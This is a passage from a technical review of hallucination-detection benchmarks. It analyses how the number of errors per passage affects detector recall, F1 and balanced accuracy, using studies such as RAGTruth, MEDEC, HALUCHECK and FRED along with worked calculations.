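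Another problem is that the theory assumes independence, but claims in a passage can share evidence, and a detector can misjudge them together. The review *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) cites later work on correlated noise. The theory also assumes that the tester knows how the scores of true claims vary. A developer has to estimate this variation from error-free passages, and repeat the estimate for each new scoring method. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, applying a cut-off tuned for one sentence-scoring method to another reduced F1 from 70% to 21% in the worst case.

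### A comparison of rules on long answers

The same paper tested combining rules on real answers. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, wrote 500 short biographies and 400 answers about science and geography. Each model then answered every prompt ten more times, and the researchers used several consistency checks to score each claim in the original answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the reference labels by comparing the claims with Wikipedia, and GPT-4o agreed with about nine in ten of those labels on a sample.

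The researchers then combined the claim scores for each answer and measured how closely the result tracked the share of true claims. Simple averaging did best overall. With the best scoring method for each model, the average's correlation with the share of true claims was 0.60 to 0.74 on biographies and 0.37 to 0.62 on the other answers. The geometric mean and a rank-weighted average each came close, and beat simple averaging in about a fifth of cases. Using the lowest score reduced the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

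This is weak evidence against the worst-claim rule for finding single errors. The study measured how much of each answer was true, which is itself an average. Its answers also averaged 22 to 32 claims, of which 21% to 35% were false, or roughly five to ten false claims per answer. In the worked example, averaging also works better in that range. According to the paper, the lowest score may be the better choice when missing any unsupported claim would have serious consequences.

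The study also compared scoring whole sentences with scoring individual claims. The best AUROC was 80% for claims and 72% for sentences, which contained about five claims each. One likely reason is that the true parts of a partly false sentence still agree with the model's other answers, which dilutes the false part's effect on the sentence's score.

### Noticing an error and finding it

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge a text in one reading. Its benchmark, HALUCHECK, has about 43,000 pairs of correct and altered texts in English and Chinese. One part consists of Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions, and another of transcripts of AI agents at work, each with one altered turn. Three language models made the alterations at three levels of subtlety, and the researchers kept an item only if all three models rated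 it highly. In a manual check of the factual texts, about 98% of the alterations were valid.

Fourteen models had to classify a text as containing a hallucination or not, with half credit for answering "uncertain", and then quote and correct the wrong words. These are some of the results for English factual texts.

| Model | Accuracy | Answered "uncertain" | F1 for wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|
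| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 17% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 16% | 43% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65% | 56% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 16% | 25% |

The two scores are on different scales. Accuracy gives half credit for "uncertain", so a model that always gave that answer would have an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of zero. The half credit also hides differences in behaviour. GPT-5 Mini was right in about 84% of the cases where it gave a definite answer, but it gave one less than half the time.

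Part of the gap between the scores comes from the number of errors. For the Wikipedia passages, the designers altered 10%, 25% or 60% of the candidate names, dates and other entities, so one passage often contains several errors. Catching any one of them is enough for a correct verdict, while a high F1 requires finding most of them. The number of errors may also explain why models flagged more of the texts with subtle errors (82% on average) than of those with moderate errors (77%), though they flagged obvious errors most often (88%). The subtle passages could receive invented details as well as altered ones, and the subtle example that Qiu and colleagues print has six changes, compared with three in the obvious example. Qiu and colleagues report results by subtlety, not by number of errors, so this explanation is a guess.

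Each agent transcript has only one altered turn, although later turns may follow from it. The best accuracy was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese. In Chinese, the other 13 models all scored within five points of guessing. When models correctly flagged a transcript, they identified the altered turn only about half the time. Transcripts are longer than factual passages and require a different kind of checking, so these low scores can't be attributed to the single error alone.

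HALUCHECK scores seem to be a good guide to performance on natural errors in text. Across the 14 models, accuracy on its English factual texts correlated at 0.95 with accuracy on 400 texts from benchmarks of naturally occurring hallucinations. For agent transcripts, the correlation was only 0.17.

Qiu and colleagues also tested five Qwen3 models with reasoning or web search. Reasoning helped the models find and correct the wrong words. In one case, a model's reasoning included the facts that webOS belongs to LG and that Samsung televisions use Tizen, which led it to catch a swap it had missed before. Search generally helped more than reasoning did. It helped weak models most, but some of them still did worse with search than the best models did without it.

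Better evidence makes a false claim stand out more, but how much that improves the verdict depends on the combining rule. In the worked example, if search raised the average score of a false claim from 2 to 3, recall on single errors would rise from 25% to 60% under the worst-claim rule, but only from 12% to 17% under averaging.

### Errors lost in splitting

Checking claims separately prevents a single error from being diluted only if the extracted claims still contain the error. A language model that extracts claims may correct a mistake while rewriting the sentence. If it changes "launched on 18 July 1969" to "launched on 16 July 1969", the checker will correctly approve a claim that the passage never made. Oukelmoun and colleagues therefore instruct their extractor to copy claims word for word. Such changes appear to be rare. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language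 Model Outputs* reports a manual check of 410 claims, one of which misstated the original response.

An error can also lie in the connection between two facts. "Aldrin stepped onto the Moon, and Armstrong followed" gives the wrong order, but an extractor might split it into "Aldrin stepped onto the Moon" and "Armstrong stepped onto the Moon", which are both true. Akbar and colleagues have a category for claims that wrongly combine information about several people or events. Human annotators found six such claims in the 30 summaries. The detector put none of them in that category, though it may have flagged some for another reason.

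Errors can also be lost after the claims are checked. The system in *JointCQ* (2025) matches each extracted claim to the most similar sentence in the response and flags the response if any sentence has a false claim. It discards any claim that isn't similar enough to a sentence, even if the checker has found the claim false. The evaluation also treats a case as free of hallucination if the system fails to process it or can't verify it.

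How a detector splits a passage into claims affects how many errors it counts. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* gives its claim extractor an example in which one sentence about Michael Collins is split into eight claims. Three of them are that he was the command module pilot, that he was the command module pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was the command module pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. A wrong year would make one of these three false, a wrong mission two, and a wrong role all three. If a benchmark designer changes one word, one detector may therefore count one error and another three.

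## What experiments show about one error and several

The cleanest test would insert one, two and three errors into copies of the same passages and measure how often a detector flags each version. No published study of models from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. Some recent studies insert a fixed number of errors instead. Zubeldia and colleagues put four into every altered paper, and *Cross-Context Review* (2026) put five into each piece of code, script or document.

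A weak detector can look strong when each item contains several errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, a model that reviewed the work in a fresh session caught 48% of factual errors, 37% of a second type and 13% to 19% of three others, or 27% on average. If those detections were independent, the model would catch at least one error in 81% of items containing one error of each type.

Other studies either sort passages by the number of errors already in them, or vary the number of errors but measure something other than whether a detector flags the passage.

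### Detection of whole passages

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) report the most direct recent figures in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*. They compared five decision models, which choose between fixed verdicts and give a probability for each, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a general language model. One of their datasets, RAGTruth, contains answers, news summaries and business descriptions that language models wrote from source material. The errors arose naturally in that writing, and human annotators marked each span (a continuous stretch of words) that the source contradicted or did not support.

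Perplexity's decision model, pplx, flagged 57% of the RAGTruth responses with one marked span and 96% of those with three or more. In a second dataset, where the errors were violations of explicit instructions instead of false claims, it flagged 46% of responses with one violation and 74% of those with three or more. GPT-6 Sol did better on single errors, flagging 91% of the one-span responses and 76% of the one-violation responses.

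These gaps are close to what the formula for independent judgments predicts. On RAGTruth, pplx flagged only 3.2% of error-free responses, so its 57% recall on responses with a single span implies a per-claim detection rate of about 56%. If it judged each span independently, it would flag 92% of responses with three spans and 96% of those with four. On the instruction dataset, the same calculation predicts 77% for three violations. The observed rate was slightly lower, at 74%, even though that group includes responses with more than three violations, so pplx may tend to miss violations together.

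The number of errors also affects which model looks better. Liu and colleagues report nearly identical balanced accuracy for pplx and GPT-6 Sol on RAGTruth. The one-span column below combines each model's recall on one-span responses with its false-alarm rate.

| Model | Error-free responses flagged | One-span responses flagged | Balanced accuracy, one span | Balanced accuracy, all faulty responses |
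|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx | 3.2% | 57% | 77% | 82.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 28.8% | 91% | 81% | 82.7% |

On responses with three or more error spans, pplx has a balanced accuracy of 96%, while GPT-6 Sol's false alarms limit it to at most 86%. GPT-6 Sol would therefore score higher on a benchmark made only of single errors, and pplx would score higher on one made only of responses with many errors.

An older study with inserted errors, *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023), found a similar pattern. The researchers had ChatGPT make small edits to summaries that people had already checked, and annotators decided whether each edited summary still agreed with its source. The average balanced accuracy of 13 models rose from 59.2% on summaries with one type of harmful edit to 74.1% on those with four. If the error-free summaries were the same in each comparison, recall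 on the summaries with errors must have risen by twice as much, or about 30 points.

However, Laban and colleagues counted types of edit rather than individual errors, so a summary with three wrong names has a lower count than one with a single wrong name and an inserted "not". The types also differ in difficulty. A summary with all four types always contains an inserted negation, which the models detected most accurately. Their average balanced accuracy was 69.7% on summaries with a negation and 61.4% on those with a changed name or phrase. Part of the rise may therefore come from easier errors.

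### What else changes when a passage has more errors

Responses with one natural error may differ from responses with three in many other ways, so Liu and colleagues describe their comparisons between subgroups as observational. In RAGTruth, one such difference is the task each response was written for. The table uses figures from Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), who introduced the dataset in *RAGTruth* and trained a Llama 2 13B model to detect its errors.

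| Task | Marked spans per faulty response | Faulty responses the trained model flagged |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 1.2 | 55% |
| Answers to questions | 1.7 | 76% |
| Business descriptions | 2.2 | 91% |

The model may have done best on business descriptions because they contain more errors, or because their errors are easier to check against the structured data the writer received, and the table can't show which. Suppose recall were 55% on summaries and 91% on business descriptions, regardless of the number of errors. If the one-span responses were half summaries and half business descriptions, and the three-span responses were all business descriptions, recall would appear to rise with the number of errors, from 73% to 91%. Comparing responses within each task would remove this problem.

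Faulty responses by GPT-4 had an average of 1.2 marked spans, compared with 2.3 for Llama 2 13B. A weaker model may make mistakes that are more obvious as well as more numerous.

Niu and colleagues found that responses with more errors also tend to be longer. Detectors are more likely to flag longer responses by accident. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated responses tended to be longer and that simple length statistics often detected them as well as more sophisticated methods. A detector that responds to length could therefore do better on passages with several errors without finding any of them.

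Detection also depends on how obvious the errors are. On RAGTruth, recall for pplx fell from 71% to 42% on responses whose errors annotators had all marked as subtle. A response with three errors is less likely to contain only subtle ones, partly because each additional error is another chance for one to be obvious. If 30% of all errors were subtle and they fell at random, 30% of one-error responses would contain only subtle errors, compared with about 3% of three-error responses. This effect would distort the comparison between one error and several only if each error in the three-error responses were also more likely to be obvious, for example because weaker models wrote those responses.

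The type of error can matter more than the number. In a collection of self-contradictory documents, pplx detected 91% of the contradictions created by adding a sentence, but only 32% of those created by replacing one. That 59-point gap is larger than the 39-point gap on RAGTruth between one error span and three or more.

Labelling mistakes can also make recall appear to depend on the number of errors in a passage. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) tested a detector on 10,066 spans that people had marked as hallucinated. The detector missed 2,524 of them entirely. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to classify these misses, and it attributed 64% of them, or 16% of all the marked spans, to human labelling errors. If a dataset had this share of wrong labels, spread at random, 16% of its one-span passages would contain no error, compared with 0.4% of its three-span passages. A perfect detector would then appear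 to have a recall of 84% on one-span passages and more than 99% on three-span passages. GPT-5.4 may have attributed too many misses to labelling errors, but even a few per cent of wrong labels would lower recall mainly on one-span passages.

The error count is also uncertain. In RAGTruth, agreement between two annotators was 91.8% for whole responses but only 78.8% for spans. A span can also contain several false claims, or one false claim can extend over several spans, so the number of spans only roughly measures the number of errors.

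Datasets also differ in more than the number of errors per passage. Liu and colleagues also used HADTest, in which GPT-4o had inserted a single error into each faulty response, and FAVABench, which has natural errors. In more than half of the FAVABench passages with a false statement, annotators had also marked an invented or exaggerated one. When asked to find false statements, pplx flagged 72% of the faulty passages in FAVABench and 59% of those in HADTest. The additional errors may not explain this gap, because pplx also flagged 42% of the error-free passages in FAVABench, against 6% in HADTest. Its balanced accuracy was therefore lower on FAVABench, 65% compared with 77%.

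### Finding the wrong words

*SOPO* trains a small model to locate the unsupported words in RAGTruth responses and scores it by comparing the characters it marks with those the annotators marked. The hardest responses were often those with exactly one unsupported span. On these, the average F1 was 0.559 after standard reinforcement learning and 0.584 after the paper's own method, which adds hints from a teacher model. The researchers attribute the difficulty to false positives, because the model also marks correct words in an otherwise accurate response.

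That explanation is plausible, but F1 tends to be lower for one span even if the detector is equally good at finding each span. The score can be written as

F1 = 2 × correct marks / (2 × correct marks + false marks + missed characters)

Suppose all spans have the same length, and a detector finds every erroneous span but also marks one correct span. If the passage has one erroneous span, F1 is 2/3, or 0.67. If it has four, F1 is 8/9, or 0.89. The same false positive lowers F1 three times as much in the first passage as in the second.

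Missed spans have a similar effect. F1 is zero if the detector misses the only span in a passage, but 0.86 if it misses one of four. The table gives the average F1 for a detector that finds each true span with 60% probability, independently of the others.

| What else the detector marks | 1 true span | 2 true spans | 4 true spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| One correct span in every passage | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

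Average F1 rises with the number of spans in both rows, even though the chance of finding any particular span stays the same. The second row also shows why F1 isn't a substitute for passage recall. That detector marks something in every passage, so its passage recall is 100% for any number of spans, and its false-alarm rate is also 100%.

The overall results in *SOPO* suggest that missed errors matter at least as much as false positives, though the balance could be different in one-span responses. The researchers' best model had a precision of 67.3% and a recall of 59.8%. For every 100 characters that annotators marked, it marked about 60 correctly, missed 40 and marked 29 others by mistake. Some of those 29 were in error-free responses.

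Small mistakes about where a span begins and ends can also lower the score. If the true span has 10 characters and the model marks those plus 10 more, F1 is 0.67. If the true span has 100 characters and the model marks 10 extra, F1 is 0.95. A response with one error often has less wrong text than a response with several, so the same mistake tends to lower its score more. When the detector in *SHAM-Bench* marked too much, its spans averaged 23 words longer than the annotators' spans.

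A fairer comparison would separately report the share of true spans found and the number of false marks per passage. In the second row of the table, these would be 60% and one, however many errors the passage contained.

### Changes in an average score

Before language models became common as detectors, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues tested whether automatic metrics gave lower scores to summaries with more errors in *GO FIGURE* (2020). They inserted up to one, two or three errors into human-written reference summaries, using 500 source-summary pairs from each of three collections: one-sentence summaries of BBC news (XSUM), longer news summaries, and summarized conversations.

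One metric, FEQA, generates questions from the summary and checks whether the source gives the same answers. Another, ROUGE-1, counts shared words. Entity errors are wrong names and similar details. These are some of the average scores on XSUM.

| Metric and type of error | No inserted errors | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEQA, entity errors | 27.87 | 23.20 | 20.05 | 15.81 |
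| FEQA, other errors | 27.87 | 26.94 | 26.55 | 26.06 |
| ROUGE-1, other errors | 10.61 | 10.76 | 10.86 | 10.92 |

FEQA scores fell by 12 points after up to three entity errors, but by less than 2 points after up to three errors of other kinds. ROUGE-1 scores were higher for the faulty summaries in the last row than for the originals, and they rose with each additional error.

Gabriel and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the number of errors and the average score. For FEQA it rounds to −1.00 for both types of error, although one decline is about eight times as large as the other, because correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, not how far the score falls. With three equally spaced points, any score that falls at each step has a correlation of −0.87 or stronger. Three averages in random order would do this one time in six.

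An average can also fall steadily while the scores of individual summaries overlap almost completely. Suppose, for illustration, that FEQA scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 in both the original and the altered summaries. The drop from 27.87 to 26.94 would then correspond to an AUROC of 51%, barely better than guessing. The drop after one entity error would correspond to 57%, and the drop after three to 67%. The experiment shows that errors lower FEQA scores on average, but not how often FEQA could detect a faulty summary.

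Results on individual model-written summaries were much weaker. The researchers annotated 250 for XSUM and 250 for the conversations, and compared the level of error in each summary with its score. FEQA's correlations were 0.04 and −0.03. The strongest correlation for any of the ten metrics was −0.17, for BERTScore on XSUM.

Natural errors may be harder for these metrics, but averaging also affects the correlations. The first calculation used three averages, which remove almost all the variation between summaries, while the second used individual summaries, whose scores also vary with subject, length and wording. Correlations would probably have been much weaker for individual summaries with inserted errors too, so the difference between inserted and natural errors can't explain the whole fall from nearly −1 to nearly 0.

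### The number of errors a model reports

The recent experiment closest to the missing test is in radiology. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 insert exactly one, two or three significant errors into reports. Some reports had false findings added and others had true ones removed. Language models then compared each altered report with the original and listed the errors. An expert who checked 100 altered reports judged 6 implausible.

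The models found most of the false findings, whether a report had one, two or three. They did worse with missing findings, and reported too few whenever a report had more than one. This suggests the per-claim detection rate can fall as errors are added, even if passage recall does not.

Bologna and colleagues report the average number of errors found, so readers can't tell how often the models found none. If a model finds an average of 1.5 errors in reports that contain three, it may have found one or two in every report, or all three in half of them and none in the rest. Passage recall would be 100% in the first case and 50% in the second. The models also had the correct report for comparison, which made their task easier.

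Experts also counted the errors already present in a second set of reports. Most models reported too many errors when the experts had found fewer than six, and too few when the experts had found more. Some apparent detections in reports with only one error may therefore be accidental.

The wording of the prompt can also change how many errors a model reports. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) gives examples from tests of language errors. GPT-4o reported one error in a text when the prompt suggested no number and six when it suggested six, but the five it added were trivial or not errors at all. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 11 reported errors to two when the prompt suggested two. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported two errors when the prompt suggested five, although the text contained more than two. An experiment that varies the number of errors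 should therefore use the same prompt throughout and give no hint of how many to expect.

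## Choosing how many errors a benchmark passage contains

Researchers who insert errors into passages can decide how many each passage gets, while those who collect natural errors have to accept whatever number they find. Each way of setting the number rules out some measurements. Recent benchmarks use exactly one error per passage, a limit for each type of error, a number that grows with the length of the passage, or however many errors a model made. *GO FIGURE* has levels of up to one, two or three errors.

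### Exactly one error: MEDEC

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,848 clinical texts, each with one error or none. The error concerns a diagnosis, the next step in managing the patient, a treatment, a drug or the organism causing a disease.

Most of the texts (3,360) come from medical exam questions. Annotators with medical backgrounds made a correct text by writing the right answer into the patient's story, or a faulty one by writing in a wrong answer. In one example, a newborn has a tender, swollen left collarbone. The correct text says that staff pinned the baby's sleeve to the shirt, and the wrong options included surgery and physical therapy.

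The other 488 texts are real notes from three hospital systems in Washington state. Medical students altered half of them by changing one term in each. Each change had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so a careful reader can find evidence of the error in the note itself.

The benchmark's three tasks are to detect whether the text contains an error, give the number of the wrong sentence, and rewrite that sentence. Ben Abacha and colleagues score the first two by accuracy and the third by similarity to a reference correction. A correct answer can score low on similarity if its wording differs from the reference. For one patient, the reference diagnosis is "Bruton agammaglobulinemia", and several models wrote "X-linked agammaglobulinemia", which is the same disease.

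Ben Abacha and colleagues don't explain why they chose one error, but the tasks suggest some reasons. A single sentence number is a complete answer only if the text contains a single error. With three errors, the designers would need a rule for scoring partly correct lists. One error also needs only one reference correction, which saves medically trained annotators time. The whole text is also easy to label, because one statement known to be wrong makes it incorrect.

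A single change also allows the matched-pair test described earlier. The hospital part of MEDEC doesn't allow this test because its altered and unaltered notes are about different cases.

"One error" means one inserted error. Ben Abacha and colleagues cite a survey in which one in five patients who read a clinical note reported finding a mistake. If the original clinicians made mistakes in the hospital notes, some notes labeled "correct" contain an error and some labeled "one-error" contain two.

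MEDEC can't measure how detection changes with the number of errors. It also can't measure how many true statements a model would flag if it could list everything suspicious, because the prompt states that the text is either correct or contains one error, and has the model flag at most one sentence. Detectors in ordinary use aren't told how many errors to expect, and the number a prompt suggests can strongly affect how many a model reports.

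### How doctors and models score on MEDEC

The test set has 925 texts, of which 475 contain an error. Two doctors labelled 569 of the texts under the same conditions as the models. In the table, accuracy on the sentence task also includes error-free texts that the doctor or model marked as correct.

| Doctor or model | Accuracy of verdict | Accuracy of sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | 65.9% |
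| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | 66.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 65.6% |
| o1-mini | 69.1% | 59.7% |
| o1-preview | 67.5% | 61.4% |

Both doctors beat every model on the verdict, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as good as they were at finding the sentence with the error. On hospital notes, Doctor 1 scored 76% for verdicts but only 42% for sentences. One possible reason is that these errors contradict other parts of the note, and a reader who notices a contradiction may pick the wrong statement as the error. Doctor 2's scores dropped less, from 77% to 71%.

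Models with similar accuracy can behave very differently. We can calculate from the recall figures for each error type that o1-preview flagged 452 of the 475 faulty texts (95%), but also 278 of the 450 correct ones (62%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 63% of the faulty texts and 22% of the correct ones. If each faulty text had contained several errors, Claude's recall could have risen by at most 37 percentage points and o1-preview's by at most 5.

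The two models also differed in which part of the benchmark was harder for them. o1-preview correctly judged 73% of the exam texts and 58% of the hospital notes. Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest that models may have seen the public exam material in training. But Claude did better on the private hospital notes (75%) than on the exam texts (68%), so prior exposure can't be the whole explanation.

Newer work has raised the scores. In *MedGuards*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model separately judge whether each text contained an error, with a third deciding when they disagreed, and then used the same method to locate the error. With the model Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 77.0% for detecting an error and from 31.8% to 71.6% for identifying the sentence that contained it. The 71.6% is higher than both doctors' scores, though the doctors labelled only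 part of the test set.

Better medical judgment may not explain all of the much larger gain on sentences. MedGuards matches the model's answer to the most similar sentence in the text, so an answer that the model copied inexactly can still be counted as correct. The system also improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores, from 58.9% to 71.3% for verdicts and from 41.5% to 60.9% for sentences.

*MEDIC* (Kanithi, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) reports lower scores for a range of open models. The best, GPT-OSS-120B, got 62.1% of verdicts and 48.9% of sentences right. These results seem to cover only the test set's 597 exam texts, because every verdict score corresponds to a whole number of texts out of 597.

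Some of the scores are too low to measure medical ability. Mistral-Large-3 got 33% of verdicts right and Phi-4 got 3%, although always giving the more common verdict would score at least 50%. The lowest scores are more likely to mean that the scoring program couldn't read the models' answers, though Kanithi and colleagues take the low scores as evidence that models can't reliably check clinical facts. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, had the same scoring problem with multiple-choice medical tests, where correct answers in an unexpected format were at first marked wrong.

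Warner and colleagues also included MEDEC in a suite of 30 medical benchmarks and tested models as recent as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Their overall ranking combines many benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well these models do on MEDEC. All the models with separate MEDEC scores here date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better.

### One change, several false claims

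A benchmark with one change per passage can still contain passages with several false claims. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (Warr, Anthony and colleagues, 2026) used reports on cancer scans from Oxford hospitals, each with a detailed findings section and a short conclusion. The researchers altered only the conclusion, so that any inconsistency would be between the two sections and a reader could detect it without seeing the scan.

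The benchmark contains 8,500 faulty reports, made from 3,000 test reports by creating a separate altered copy for each type of change that applied. Because each copy has only one change, recall can be calculated for each type. Three types replace a word or phrase, such as "left" with "right". The other two replace the whole conclusion, either with one from another report or with one that reverses whether the patient has active disease. A replaced conclusion can contain many false claims but counts as one error.

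The table compares the researchers' largest specialist model, which they trained on reports containing the same kinds of change, to a crude rule that flags a report if its two sections share few words.

| Change to the conclusion | Flagged by word-overlap rule | Flagged by specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right swapped | 2.8% | 96.0% |
| Body site swapped | 4.4% | 95.3% |
| Severity changed | 4.7% | 96.6% |
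| Conclusion from another report | 37.1% | 99.0% |
| Conclusion with opposite disease status | 77.3% | 99.0% |
| None | 13.2% | 7.9% |

The word-overlap rule uses no medical knowledge, yet it catches over three-quarters of the conclusions with the opposite disease status. It is useless for the smaller changes. Replaced conclusions make up 41% of the faulty reports, so catching them can raise a detector's overall recall even if it rarely detects a single wrong word. Warr and colleagues partly avoid this by averaging recall across the five types, but two of the five are replaced conclusions.

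On that measure, a specialist model with 15 million parameters had a balanced accuracy of 94.4%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 84.0% with the best prompt and 94.4% after training on the task. Some of the benefit of training was specific to the inserted words. When the researchers left certain pairs of severity terms out of the training errors, recall on those pairs fell by 1.5 to 26 points.

The design can't measure how well a model detects mistakes that appear in both sections, or mistakes in the findings that the conclusion never mentions. It also treats the original reports as correct. Clinicians had later added corrections to seven of the test reports, and the best specialist model caught four of these natural errors.

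### A limit for each type of error

In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) tested how highlighting suspicious sentences affects people who use AI answers. They had GPT-5 write 100 answers based on documents from fictional companies, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each answer could include one claim that contradicted the documents and one that the documents didn't support.

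| | No unsupported claim | One unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| No contradiction | 37 answers | 24 answers |
| One contradiction | 18 answers | 21 answers |

The researchers inserted errors to create cases where people would need to check the answer. They wanted to cover all four combinations because some of their highlights distinguished the two types by colour. Twelve participants answered 78% of questions correctly without highlights, 84% with one colour and 88% with two.

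A grid like this could also be used to test whether a detector misses different types of error independently. Suppose it misses 40% of answers with only a contradiction and 50% of those with only an unsupported claim. If the misses are independent and there are no false alarms, it should miss 20% of the answers with both. But the grid can't show what happens when an answer has two contradictions, because it allows only one error of each type. Kamei and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study.

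Even with a limit, the number of errors depends on whether one counts inserted errors or faulty sentences. The researchers inserted 84 errors but labelled 104 sentences as faulty, so some errors apparently spanned more than one sentence. GPT-5 both wrote the errors and served as the detector, which may partly explain why it flagged all 104 faulty sentences. It also flagged 19 of the 501 supported sentences. At that rate, with about six sentences per answer, roughly one in five error-free answers would have at least one sentence wrongly flagged if the mistakes were independent.

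### More errors in longer passages

Tan, Huang and Wu (2025), in *FRED*, inserted errors into answers to financial questions, adding more to longer passages. They said they aimed to alter short and long texts to a similar extent. One error may make a one-sentence answer entirely wrong but leaves nearly all of a long report correct.

One example starts with a sentence about interest on bonds due in September 2018. The altered version changes the date to August 2008 and adds a sentence saying the money funded "confidential environmental initiatives". A short answer can therefore have two errors under this scheme.

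Scaling the number of errors with passage length keeps the error density roughly constant, but makes the effects of length and error count impossible to separate. The detector from the earlier calculations, which catches 60% of false claims and wrongly flags 2% of true ones, can serve as an example, with the density held at 5%.

| Passage | Passage recall | Passage false-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
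|---|---|---|---|
| 20 claims, 1 error | 73% | 33% | 70% |
| 60 claims, 3 errors | 98% | 70% | 64% |
| 60 claims, 1 error | 88% | 70% | 59% |

Recall is much higher on the long passage with three errors than on the short one with a single error, but balanced accuracy is lower. With only these two kinds of passage, a benchmark designer can't tell how much of either change comes from the additional errors. The designer would also need the third kind, a long passage with only one error.

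Tan and colleagues' results illustrate that a detector can recognise most faulty passages while missing individual errors. OpenAI's o3 recognised 94.5% of the faulty passages, but its overall recall across the six error types was 75.6%. GPT-4.1 mini recognised 98.4%, with an overall recall of 58.4%. A model could produce this gap by catching only some of the errors in a passage, or by finding an error but assigning it to the wrong type.

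False alarms also helped GPT-4.1 mini, since only 64% of the passages it flagged were faulty. The prompt may have encouraged these false alarms by introducing the text as "a passage with factual errors" before saying what to do if there were none. The best of the researchers' own models, a version of Phi-4 trained on 36,000 examples, recognised 96.7% of the faulty passages, and 98.3% of those it flagged were faulty.

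### However many errors the model makes

The remaining option is to collect a model's answers and have people mark every error. Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) did this in *HalluTruthQA-4K* for 4,000 Arabic questions on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. They used a single model, Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, so that differences in ability or style between models wouldn't affect the answers. Experts marked each independent error separately, and reviewers checked their work.

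Of the 1,789 answers with an error, 396 (22.1%) had more than one. Those 396 contained 1,026 marked errors, an average of 2.6 each. A benchmark passage with one error therefore resembles most faulty answers in this collection, but 42% of the marked errors were in answers that had more than one.

The average differs by subject.

| Subject | Answers with an error | Marked errors per faulty answer |
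|---|---|---|
| History | 35.3% | 1.13 |
| Science | 46.4% | 1.14 |
| Islamic knowledge | 49.7% | 1.38 |
| Geography | 47.5% | 1.70 |

Science and geography answers were about equally likely to contain errors, but faulty geography answers had many more errors than faulty science answers. Choosing a realistic number of errors for a test passage therefore requires more than the share of answers that are faulty.

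Natural errors show a designer what detectors will encounter in a particular model's output, but they take more work to label. The annotator has to check the whole answer for errors instead of knowing where one was inserted. Even after a full check, the count is only approximate. Bekhouche and colleagues, for example, marked a completely unusable answer as a single error, however many false claims it contained.

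Designers also lose control over anything that varies with the errors, such as length. In this collection, faulty answers averaged 36 words and error-free ones 27. The share of answers with an error rose from 20% for those of up to five words to 59% for those of 16 to 30 words, then levelled off at 51% to 56% for longer answers.

Some studies report how much of the text is wrong instead of how many errors it has. In a pilot study in *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the small open model Qwen3-8B answered financial questions from supplied evidence. On average, 2.77% of the tokens in an answer were hallucinated (median 1.87%). Yet when the model answered the same question eight times, at least one answer had a hallucination 94.7% of the time.

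These percentages can't be converted into an error count. In a 500-token answer, 2.77% is about 14 tokens, which could be one invented phrase or several wrong figures. The share also depends on how much text the method marks for each error. When an answer misstates the percentage by which revenue fell, BALTO marks only the figure. Marking the whole claim would give a larger share for the same error.

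### Why the natural number varies

Length is the most obvious reason that some texts contain more errors than others, because each additional claim is another chance to be wrong. But the number of errors can also differ greatly between texts of the same length. The table gives averages from *SHAM-Bench* for five of the collections it combines.

| Texts | Words per text | Words marked as wrong |
|---|---|---|
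| News summaries in RAGTruth | 124 | 3.6 |
| Business descriptions in RAGTruth | 182 | 7.2 |
| Biographies by GPT-3.5 | 182 | 41.4 |
| Answers to open questions in FAVABench | 278 | 42.5 |
| Short summaries by models from 2020 or earlier | 21 | 9.5 |

The biographies are as long as the business descriptions but have nearly six times as many wrong words. The models received the facts for the business descriptions as structured data, whereas GPT-3.5 wrote the biographies from memory. Differences between the models and between the rules for marking errors probably contribute too. In the short summaries, nearly half of the words were marked as wrong even though the models had the source text, which shows how much the model can matter.

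Long answers that a model writes from memory normally contain several errors. The biographies and the science and geography answers described earlier, written by models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, averaged roughly five to ten false claims each. A benchmark with one error per passage would represent such answers poorly.

Passage length and accuracy together determine whether single errors are realistic. The table gives the share of faulty passages that would contain exactly one error if every claim had the same chance of being false, independently of the others.

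| Chance that a claim is false | 20 claims | 60 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 73% |
| 5% | 59% | 15% |
| 25% | 2% | Almost none |

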